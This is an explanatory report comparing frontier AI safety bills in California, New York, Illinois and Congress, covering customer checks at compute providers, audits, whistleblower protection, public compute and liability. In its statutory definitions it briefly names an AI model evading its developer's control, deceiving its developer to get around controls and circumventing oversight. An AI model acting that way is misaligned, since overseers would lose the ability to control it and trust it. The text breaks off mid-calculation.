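# Customer checks, audits, whistleblower protection and public compute in frontier AI safety bills

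## What frontier AI safety bills contain besides liability

A frontier AI safety bill is proposed legislation about the companies that train the most capable AI models. These bills deal with a short list of disasters and leave out most of what people call AI regulation, such as rules on biased hiring software or copyright. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first of them to become law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, also requires the incident to take one of three forms: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a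 serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Most of the argument over frontier AI safety bills has been about liability, or who pays when a model causes a disaster. But SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that started the argument and that the governor vetoed, also contained four measures that have little to do with liability: identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, independent audits of developers, protection for employees who report dangers, and a publicly owned computing cluster.

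### Liability, and duties that apply beforehand

Customer checks, audits and whistleblower protection can apply before an AI model causes harm, whereas courts decide liability afterwards. Suppose that a company trains a powerful model in a rented data center, skips a test that it had publicly promised to run, and releases the model. A criminal group then uses the model to shut down a regional power grid, and people die. Under liability rules, a court hears a claim for damages or penalties and orders the company to pay if it did not take reasonable care. The prospect of that judgment may have made the company more careful, but nobody outside the company had to check anything before the grid failed. Under the other measures, the data center operator would have had to record who its customer was, an auditor would have had to compare the promised tests with the ones the company ran, and an engineer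 who knew about the skipped test could have reported it without losing her job.

SB 1047 had both kinds of rule. According to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the state's Attorney General could have sued for damages and for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeated violation. If that computing power cost 100 million dollars, the maximum penalty would have been 10 million dollars, or 30 million for a repeated violation. The two kinds of rule overlapped somewhat, since the Attorney General could also have sought the penalty over an imminent threat to public safety, before any harm occurred.

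Duties that apply before any harm occurs also need penalties, but of a different kind. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation if it fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety promises, whether or not anyone is hurt. The law does not otherwise change existing law, so the families in the example keep whatever claims they already had.

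### Which companies the bills reach

Two numbers usually decide whether a company has any duties. The first is computation, and all five of the main American instruments start from the same figure: 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. SB 1047's definition of a computing cluster gives a sense of the scale. It took in machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, at its full theoretical speed, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds to reach the threshold, which is about eleven and a half days. (Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so the training would take longer.)

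The bills use training compute as a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure before a model exists. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it. SB 53 includes early determination and external verifiability among the factors California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends updates to the definitions each year. The proxy is imprecise, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

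The second threshold is an amount of money. SB 1047 covered a model only if training it cost more than $100 million. SB 53 uses the company's revenue instead. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois copied both figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover firms that only build on another company's model. A bank that runs its customer service on a rented model, for example, has nothing to file under that law.

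Under California's lighter tier of rules, a smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. But the clause on civil penalties applies only to large frontier developers, so the reporting duties carry no fine of their own for smaller ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that a bipartisan group introduced in July 2026, classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. It defines a large developer as one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A very large developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test matters for young laboratories that rely on investors' money. One with revenue of $100 million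 a year and $2 billion in development spending belongs to California's lighter tier but would belong to the federal bill's middle tier. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, but the clause gives it no power to lower them, even though cheaper training methods could let developers below the thresholds build models with dangerous capabilities.

### The four measures

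Customer checks, also called know-your-customer (KYC) rules after the practice in banking, apply to compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to establish who a customer was, how it paid and whether it intended to train a model covered by the bill, and to keep records for the Attorney General to inspect. Customer checks address cases in which the state doesn't know who the developers are, while every other duty in these bills presupposes that it does.

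Independent audit rules require the developer to hire an outside body to examine whether it complies with the law and with its own safety promises. In Illinois, the only state that requires these audits, the developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The audits are meant to catch a company that publishes a careful policy and then quietly departs from it, as in the power grid example.

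Employees may be the first to know of a danger, but a confidentiality agreement or the fear of dismissal can keep them quiet. Whistleblower protections therefore bar developers from silencing or punishing workers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. In California, workers can report to the Attorney General and sue an employer that retaliates.

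Public compute is computing power that a government builds or pays for and lends to researchers and others outside the large companies, few of whom can afford the machines needed for serious work on advanced models. It puts no duty on any company. Both California bills provided for a state cluster called CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. SB 53 sets up a 14-member consortium to plan it, but the clause has no effect until the legislature appropriates money. Of the four measures, this one is the least connected to catastrophic risk, since its statutory aims are research that benefits the public and wider access to computing.

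People often use "audit" to mean a test of a model, which is usually called an evaluation. In an evaluation, testers find out what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network unaided. An auditor examines the company, checking whether it ran the evaluations it had promised, whether it ran them before release, and whether the responsible staff had the authority to act on the results. A company can therefore release a dangerous model and still pass its audit, if its own rules permitted the release. On outside evaluation, SB 53 requires only that a large developer disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

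The FRONTIER Act would add a different kind of examination by requiring each very large developer to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government. According to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supporter's account, the organization assesses whether the developer's safety rules, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. This differs from a compliance audit, which takes the rules as given.

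### Safety frameworks, incident reports and shutdown powers

The rules that an auditor checks, and that a whistleblower may report a breach of, come mostly from the safety framework. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to write one, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics:

1. how the developer uses national, international and industry standards;
2. the thresholds by which it judges that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
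3. the mitigations it applies when a model reaches them;
4. how it reviews those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. when and how it updates the framework;
7. cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
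9. the internal governance that makes the rest happen;
10. risks from its own internal use of its models, including a model that circumvents oversight.

The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model.

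California's SB 53 prescribes the topics a company's framework must cover but leaves the content to the company, so a cautious developer that writes strict rules may be penalized for breaking them, while a careless one can easily comply with its own weaker rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this arrangement as a way to produce evidence while the technology is changing quickly. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices, and public bodies verify their claims. SB 53 is more developed on the companies' role than on verification, for which the state has the companies' own documents, incident reports and whatever employees disclose. The report expects that California will have to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The FRONTIER Act is stricter about content,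 with federal minimum requirements for frameworks.

Some bills require developers to report safety incidents to the government. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A frontier developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois shortened the 15-day deadline to 72 hours, the period in SB 1047.

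The injury condition in SB 53 narrows the duty to report considerably. On a plain reading, a developer whose model weights are stolen need not report the theft if nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition for stolen weights or loss of control.

Shutdown powers are the rarest of these provisions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to promptly halt training and operation of the covered models they controlled, and cluster operators to be able to cut off a customer's models. The developer's own protocol would have set the conditions for using this capability. SB 53 has no similar provision. The FRONTIER Act would give the power to the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally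 for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time, subject to court review.

### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Customer checks | Independent audit | Whistleblower protection | Public compute | Is it law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Yes | Yes, yearly from 2026 | Yes | Plan for CalCompute | No, vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | No | No | Yes | Plan for CalCompute, subject to funding | Yes, in effect since January 1, 2026 |
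| RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) | No | No | No | No | Yes, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Yes | No | Yes, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal, 2026) | None in sponsors' summary | Yes, plus licensed verification of the largest developers | None in sponsors' summary | None in sponsors' summary | No, introduced July 23, 2026 |

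The entries for New York and Illinois are based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the first chamber passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that, among the final state laws, only Illinois's requires audits and only New York's lacks whistleblower provisions.

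No enacted law in the table contains customer checks, and public compute remains only as a plan, in one state. All three states enacted requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. This fits the conclusion of *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that the most demanding state bills failed and the more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. That analysis runs only to June 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on July 6 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, which includes an audit duty that California had dropped a year earlier.

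The federal bill could override some of these state rules. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as examples of what the clause targets. The barred subjects do not include whistleblower protection, so the California and Illinois whistleblower rules might stand even if Congress displaced those states' related requirements.

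## Customer checks at compute providers, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, two researchers, a federal agency and the California legislature each drew up a proposal for compute providers to check their customers. The idea came from banking, where American law has required such checks for decades.

### How banks check their customers

When a trading company applies to open an account at an American bank, the bank must establish that the company exists and identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25 percent of it. The bank assesses how likely the company is to launder money, asks more questions if the risk looks high, and monitors the account for as long as it stays open. It reports anything suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department office that enforces the rules.

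Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and that compliance was low. In 1985 the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty, and reporting by banks rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive. Because banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some people split larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Others hid behind shell companies, so FinCEN issued a rule that was to make companies disclose who controls them from January 2024.

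Most of the cost falls on the banks. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. The US figure is nearly 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget allotted to the regulator, FinCEN, which included funding for 350 staff. None of these figures measures how much money laundering the checks prevent. The rise in reports after 1985 is evidence that penalties change what banks do, but banks can file more reports without catching or deterring any criminals.

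### Egan and Heim's scheme for compute

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim preferred customer checks to a ban. They pointed out that nobody can recall an exported chip, whereas a provider can see how much computing power a customer is using and cut off access at any time. They also expected the checks to show the government which companies, including American ones, were training the most capable models.

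The checks would apply above a threshold of total operations. Providers already have the data to estimate a customer's total, because they charge by the chip-hour, and multiplying hours by a chip's speed gives the maximum number of operations the customer could have used. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which by one estimate had cost $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have qualified. The government would review the threshold regularly, lowering it if better algorithms achieved the same results with less compute and raising it if society became better at managing the risks.

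A customer's compute use accumulates, so the provider would keep a running count and set warnings, for instance at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The count is only a rough measure of the compute used to train a model, because a developer also runs experiments, and its total use may be two to four times what the finished model needed. A provider that relied only on billed usage would therefore check some customers who never train a model above the threshold.

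The customer would provide proof of incorporation, a registered address and lists of its directors and board members. It would also give the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers of key personnel and beneficial owners. The provider would check the information against government registries. The customer would also describe in general terms what it wanted the compute for. If a company said it would run a finished chatbot but its usage looked like a training run, the provider would have reason to ask questions.

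The provider would report a customer to the government only if it matched a high-risk profile. Possible warning signs included:

- a place on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organizations subject to export restrictions
- owners, directors or internet addresses linked to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed.

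A respectable American laboratory could trigger the last of these, and that would give the government early warning of a jump in capabilities. The provider would also keep records of any compute above the threshold that it supplied or refused to supply.

A developer could try the equivalent of financial structuring by renting from several providers and staying below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information, although antitrust law may restrict this between competitors. They took some hope from a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists.

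### The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024

At the federal level, President Trump had already signed a related order, Executive Order 13984, on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and then quickly move to new ones. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules making providers verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, directed the department to also propose making providers report foreign customers who train large AI models.

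On January 29, 2024, the department published a proposal combining the two tasks, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. This definition would have covered far more than AI, including small virtual servers, even on a free trial, and services that speed up the delivery of web pages.

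Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the provider first had to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were U.S. persons, a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the country. If they were, the checks ended there. From foreign customers, the provider had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which they used the account. It then had to verify this information, through documents or other means, until it could reasonably believe it knew who the customer was. The program also had to state when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. Providers would have had to keep the records for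 at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

The same checks would have applied to foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on. A provider that knew a reseller had failed to correct its shortcomings would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

The AI part of the proposal would have required a provider to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could lead to a foreign person training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would have given the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices, including any break-in over the past four years that had exposed model weights. The proposal set no figure for the model's size, which the department planned to specify later. An American company that invested in a foreign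 start-up and paid partly in cloud credits would also have had to report if it had reason to believe the start-up would use the credits to train such a model.

The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a $100 million training contract, it could have reached $200 million. Willful violations could have led to criminal fines and up to 20 years in prison.

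Egan and Heim had proposed thorough checks on a few very large customers of any nationality, while the department proposed lighter checks on many more customers, all of them foreign. Under the department's proposal, providers would not have had to verify or report anything when an American company with American owners rented chips to train a model, however powerful.

The department never completed the rule. The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a regulation tracker, shows no later step. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the identity checks still had a legal basis but no final rule.

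In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era export regulation. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the rescission would apparently leave no U.S. export control restricting the rental of cloud computing. Egan and Heim had described this gap in 2023, and federal officials took it up again through export controls in 2026.

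### What SB 1047 would have required of cluster operators

California's bill covered customers whatever their nationality. Its duties for compute providers appear in one short section of the vetoed text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). They would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, which the bill defined by three features:

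- networking of more than 100 gigabits per second between its machines
- a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second
- suitability for training AI.

The operator had to have written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. It had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, and means and source of payment, such as a bank account, card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It also had to obtain the email address and telephone number used to verify the customer's identity, and then assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model.

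Once the start-up was using the cluster, the operator would have to record the internet addresses it connected from and the date and time of each access. If the start-up repeatedly used that much compute, the operator would have to validate the original information and repeat the assessment before each use. The bill stated this duty to validate only for repeat customers. For new customers, it required the operator to obtain the information, and only the reference to contact details "used to verify" identity suggests that the operator also had to do some verification.

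Operators would have had to keep records of all this for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. They would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. The bill did not say when an operator should use this capability, or that a court or official could order it to. It also did not require operators to identify beneficial owners, turn anyone away or report suspicious customers. The Attorney General would have learned about a worrying customer only by asking or from someone else, so the section would mainly have helped investigators who already had a suspicion, by giving them records to search.

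An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. A covered model cost more than $100 million to train, so the penalty for a first violation would have been at most 0.05 percent of what a customer might spend training one. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. Experience with the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that penalties matter a good deal, and these were much smaller than the federal proposal's.

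### A covered model on an uncovered machine

SB 1047's threshold for models was a total of 10^26 operations, but its threshold for computing clusters was a speed. A cluster too slow to be covered could therefore still train a covered model if it ran for long enough.

Take the H100, a chip made by Nvidia that many developers used in 2024. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are numbers stored in 16 binary digits. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that training achieves 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. For 25,000 chips:

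25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

A developer with 25,000 chips could therefore reach the threshold for a covered model in less than four months. The run would probably meet the cost condition too, because it takes about 69 million chip-hours and would cost more than $100 million at any price above $1.44 per chip-hour.

The cluster definition uses the theoretical maximum, so the 40 percent does not apply. The 25,000 chips have a maximum of 25,000 × 10^15 = 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the 10^20 in the definition, which would take 100,000 chips to reach. If the 25,000 chips made up the whole cluster, its operator would have had no duty to ask who the customer was, even though the customer was training a model that the bill covered.

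At the same 40 percent, a machine exactly at the cluster threshold would finish the training in about 29 days. A developer willing to wait longer could use a smaller machine and avoid the checks. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, widened the gap. Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model. The 25,000 chips could complete that fine-tuning in about 35 days.

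The answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic, which the bill did not specify. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Nvidia also advertises double that rate for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros arranged in a set pattern, but ordinary training does not reach it.

| Arithmetic counted | Operations per second per chip | Chips needed for 10^20 | Where 25,000 chips stand |
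|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 10^15 | 100,000 | At a quarter of the threshold |
| 8-bit | About 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 | At half the threshold |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | About 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 | Roughly at the threshold |

An operator with 25,000 chips could have argued for the top row, since 16-bit arithmetic was common in training. The Attorney General could have argued for the bottom row, since a "theoretical maximum" means the highest speed a chip can reach. A sentence specifying the precision would have settled that dispute, but the gap would have remained if it specified 16-bit.

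The gap was smaller at the largest cloud companies because the definition covered the whole cluster, not just the part a customer rented. A customer using 25,000 chips in a connected cluster of 100,000 would have faced the checks. The gap mattered more at medium-sized providers, which could have rented out an entire cluster just below the threshold.

### Objections and replies

Companies that would have had to carry out customer checks raised many of the objections to them in comments on the federal proposal. Some of these objections apply only to that proposal's very broad coverage, while others would apply to any version of the checks.

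Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. A provider therefore has trouble confirming what a customer is doing. The number of chips doesn't distinguish training a new model from running a finished one for millions of users, because both take a great many. Egan and Heim argue that the provider can still learn enough from the order, which specifies the type of cluster, how the chips are connected and how long the customer wants them. This protects the customer's data, but the provider can only make an informed guess about whether the stated purpose is true.

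The government proposals also limited the personal information that compute providers would have to collect. The Commerce Department decided against requiring national identification numbers, and SB 1047 let operators ask corporate customers for the company's contact details instead of an individual's.

The trade groups focused on how much the federal rule would cover. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal's definition of services lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that it was unclear what an acceptable program would contain. SIIA, a software industry association, also complained of broad definitions and burdensome compliance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the department to separate the AI rules from the cybersecurity rules.

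These complaints apply much less to checks that begin at a very high level of compute. Only a few providers can supply that much, and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiations with a sales team. Egan and Heim suspect that providers already vet such customers to make sure they will be paid. But the number of customers above a fixed threshold would grow, since training compute was doubling every six to twelve months when they wrote. A high threshold also misses smaller models that may be dangerous, such as specialized ones that could help design chemical weapons. Lowering it to catch them would bring back the problem of cost.

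**Evasion by capable adversaries.** In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the federal checks would be a "mere inconvenience" to sophisticated state actors and might create a false sense of security. It saw more promise in another option in the proposal, which would let providers earn an exemption from the identity checks by running a program to detect and stop abuse. It especially liked the idea of providers working together in a consortium. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also preferred such programs to identity checks.

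The warning applies most strongly to small servers, which a hacker can rent with false details and abandon a few days later. Someone who needs 25,000 chips for four months probably has to pay more than $100 million and keep up a false identity the whole time. A government might manage this through a shell company, so SB 1047's lack of a requirement to identify beneficial owners was a serious weakness. The exemption would not have covered the AI training reports in any case.

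A customer could try to avoid checks by splitting a training run between providers, but technical limits and chip supply make this harder. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data, so developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster to smaller groups in different data centers. Chips were also scarce in 2023, and customers who wanted thousands of them had to ask in advance. Both obstacles could shrink as chips become easier to get and developers learn to train across distant sites. A lasting remedy would require providers to compare their customer lists, which SB 1047 did not provide for.

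Customers who dislike the checks can go to a provider in a country without them. Companies warned the Commerce Department in 2021, when it first sought comments, that restrictions on foreign customers would send business abroad. The department's later proposal also left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries. Egan and Heim accept that the United States could lose customers, and eventually its lead in cloud computing, if it acted alone for long. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide have enough power for a large training run. American companies own most of them, but only a minority contain the specialized chips. That ownership gives the United States influence over the market for a time. Egan and Heim recommend using that time to agree on common standards with other governments, following the model of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international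 rules against money laundering. As a last resort, Washington could withhold chips from countries or companies that refused to take part.

**Developers that own their clusters.** A company that trains a model on its own machines has no provider to check it. SB 1047's customer checks applied when "a customer" used a cluster, so they would not have covered such a company. Egan and Heim raised the possibility of requiring large technology companies to monitor and record their own use, but thought the government would probably need new legal authority to do so. The omission matters less if the purpose is to discover unknown developers, since a company that can build a cluster of 100,000 chips is hard to overlook. But to learn what that company is training, the government depends on the duties it places on developers themselves.

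## The California package of 2024 and why liability dominated the argument

SB 1047 placed its heaviest duties on developers, and the argument over it in 2024 was mostly about their liability if they failed to meet those duties. By June the bill also included customer checks, audits, whistleblower protection and public compute, and it still had all four when the governor vetoed it in September.

### From introduction to passage

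State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, and in June it came before an Assembly committee that rewrote much of it.

The version of the bill that reached the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) let developers exempt a planned model from the bill's other requirements by certifying that it would have no hazardous capabilities. They had to certify this before training, when there was no model to test, which the California Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks.

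The committee also made a voluntary scheme for accrediting auditors mandatory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. This rule came close to a licensing regime in which private auditors issued the licenses, although the committee maintained that the bill created no such regime.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors and, from 2027, could have changed the compute thresholds. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) complained that the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

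Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators rebuilt it around liability. It argued that nobody yet knew the best ways to prevent a catastrophe, so the state might well require the wrong measures. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted companies to design and publish their own safety protocols. Before any harm occurred, the state would act only against a company that had no protocol, failed to follow it, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

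Anthropic defended that last point by contrasting an AI model with a laptop. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. A developer can in principle train a model to refuse, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August and that Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account. By the end of the month, legislators had cut the Frontier Model Division from the bill, removed the threat of perjury charges from developers' statements to the state, and made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging its care. They also deleted a section on uniform prices for compute, which is why the final text jumps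 from section 22604 to 22606.

Anthropic had less success against the other measures. Legislators kept the customer checks, which it had asked them to delete. It had also asked them to protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the company's protocol, but they kept a much wider whistleblower clause. CalCompute shrank, although Anthropic had not asked for any change to it.

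| Provision | After the June committee | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk |
| Penalty | Up to 10 percent of development cost without labor, 30 percent for repeat violations | The same percentages of the cost of computing power, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
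| Customer checks | Identity, purpose and access records | Nearly the same |
| Audits | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026, no certificate |
| Whistleblower protection | Reports of violations to the Attorney General | Also covers reports to the Labor Commissioner, and dangers that break no law |
| Public compute | State department plans and creates CalCompute | Consortium writes a plan, if the legislature funds it |

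The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate on August 29.

### What a developer would have owed

Under the final text, a developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
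- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence law. A company meets it by being as careful as the circumstances call for, even if things go wrong. The bill named four considerations, none of them conclusive, for judging a developer's care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

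Suppose criminals use a model's precise instructions to attack a city's water system and cause $600 million in damage. The Attorney General would have had to show that the model materially enabled the attack and that the developer had broken one of its duties. The developer would have had a good defense if it had tested the model for this ability, installed safeguards as good as its rivals' and kept to its own protocol, but not if it had skipped its own tests. The comparison with rivals would have done little good if the whole industry was lax, because a developer could then have compared well by matching poor protocols.

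One clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause did not mention care, so on a plain reading, a developer that tested carefully but reached the wrong conclusion could have violated it. Courts might have read the clause together with the duty of care, but developers could not count on that.

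Under the bill, only the Attorney General could sue a developer for damages, including punitive damages. He could also seek a court order against a violation before anyone was harmed. The bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

Opponents and supporters described these rules very differently. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in an August 7 letter that the bill held the original developer liable when somebody else misused its technology (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Two trade associations, SIIA and CTA, went further in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), telling the governor that developers would have to foresee and mitigate every possible misuse. Supporters stressed how little the bill demanded. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation"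 in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) and pointed out that it had no licensing regime.

The trade associations overstated the duty, since reasonable care does not require anyone to prevent every misuse. Lofgren was right that the duty extended to what other people did with a model, but she left out that a developer could defend itself by showing that it had been careful. (She was writing before the August amendments, when the standard was still "reasonable assurance".)

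Lawyers also disputed whether the liability was new. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, argued in an August 2 letter to Wiener that existing law exposes software developers to little liability, because contracts govern most uses and block negligence claims for purely economic losses. Anthropic (2024), in a second letter on August 21, told the governor that the amended bill "clarifies existing tort law". Both were partly right, since the standard of care already existed but the penalties tied to computing costs and the rule against contracts that shift liability were new.

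Models with published weights were the hardest case, because anyone can download one and fine-tune it. Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only above the bill's thresholds for a new covered model, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The Assembly's privacy committee had doubted in June that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to leaked figures that may be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens:

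13,000,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 65,000,000

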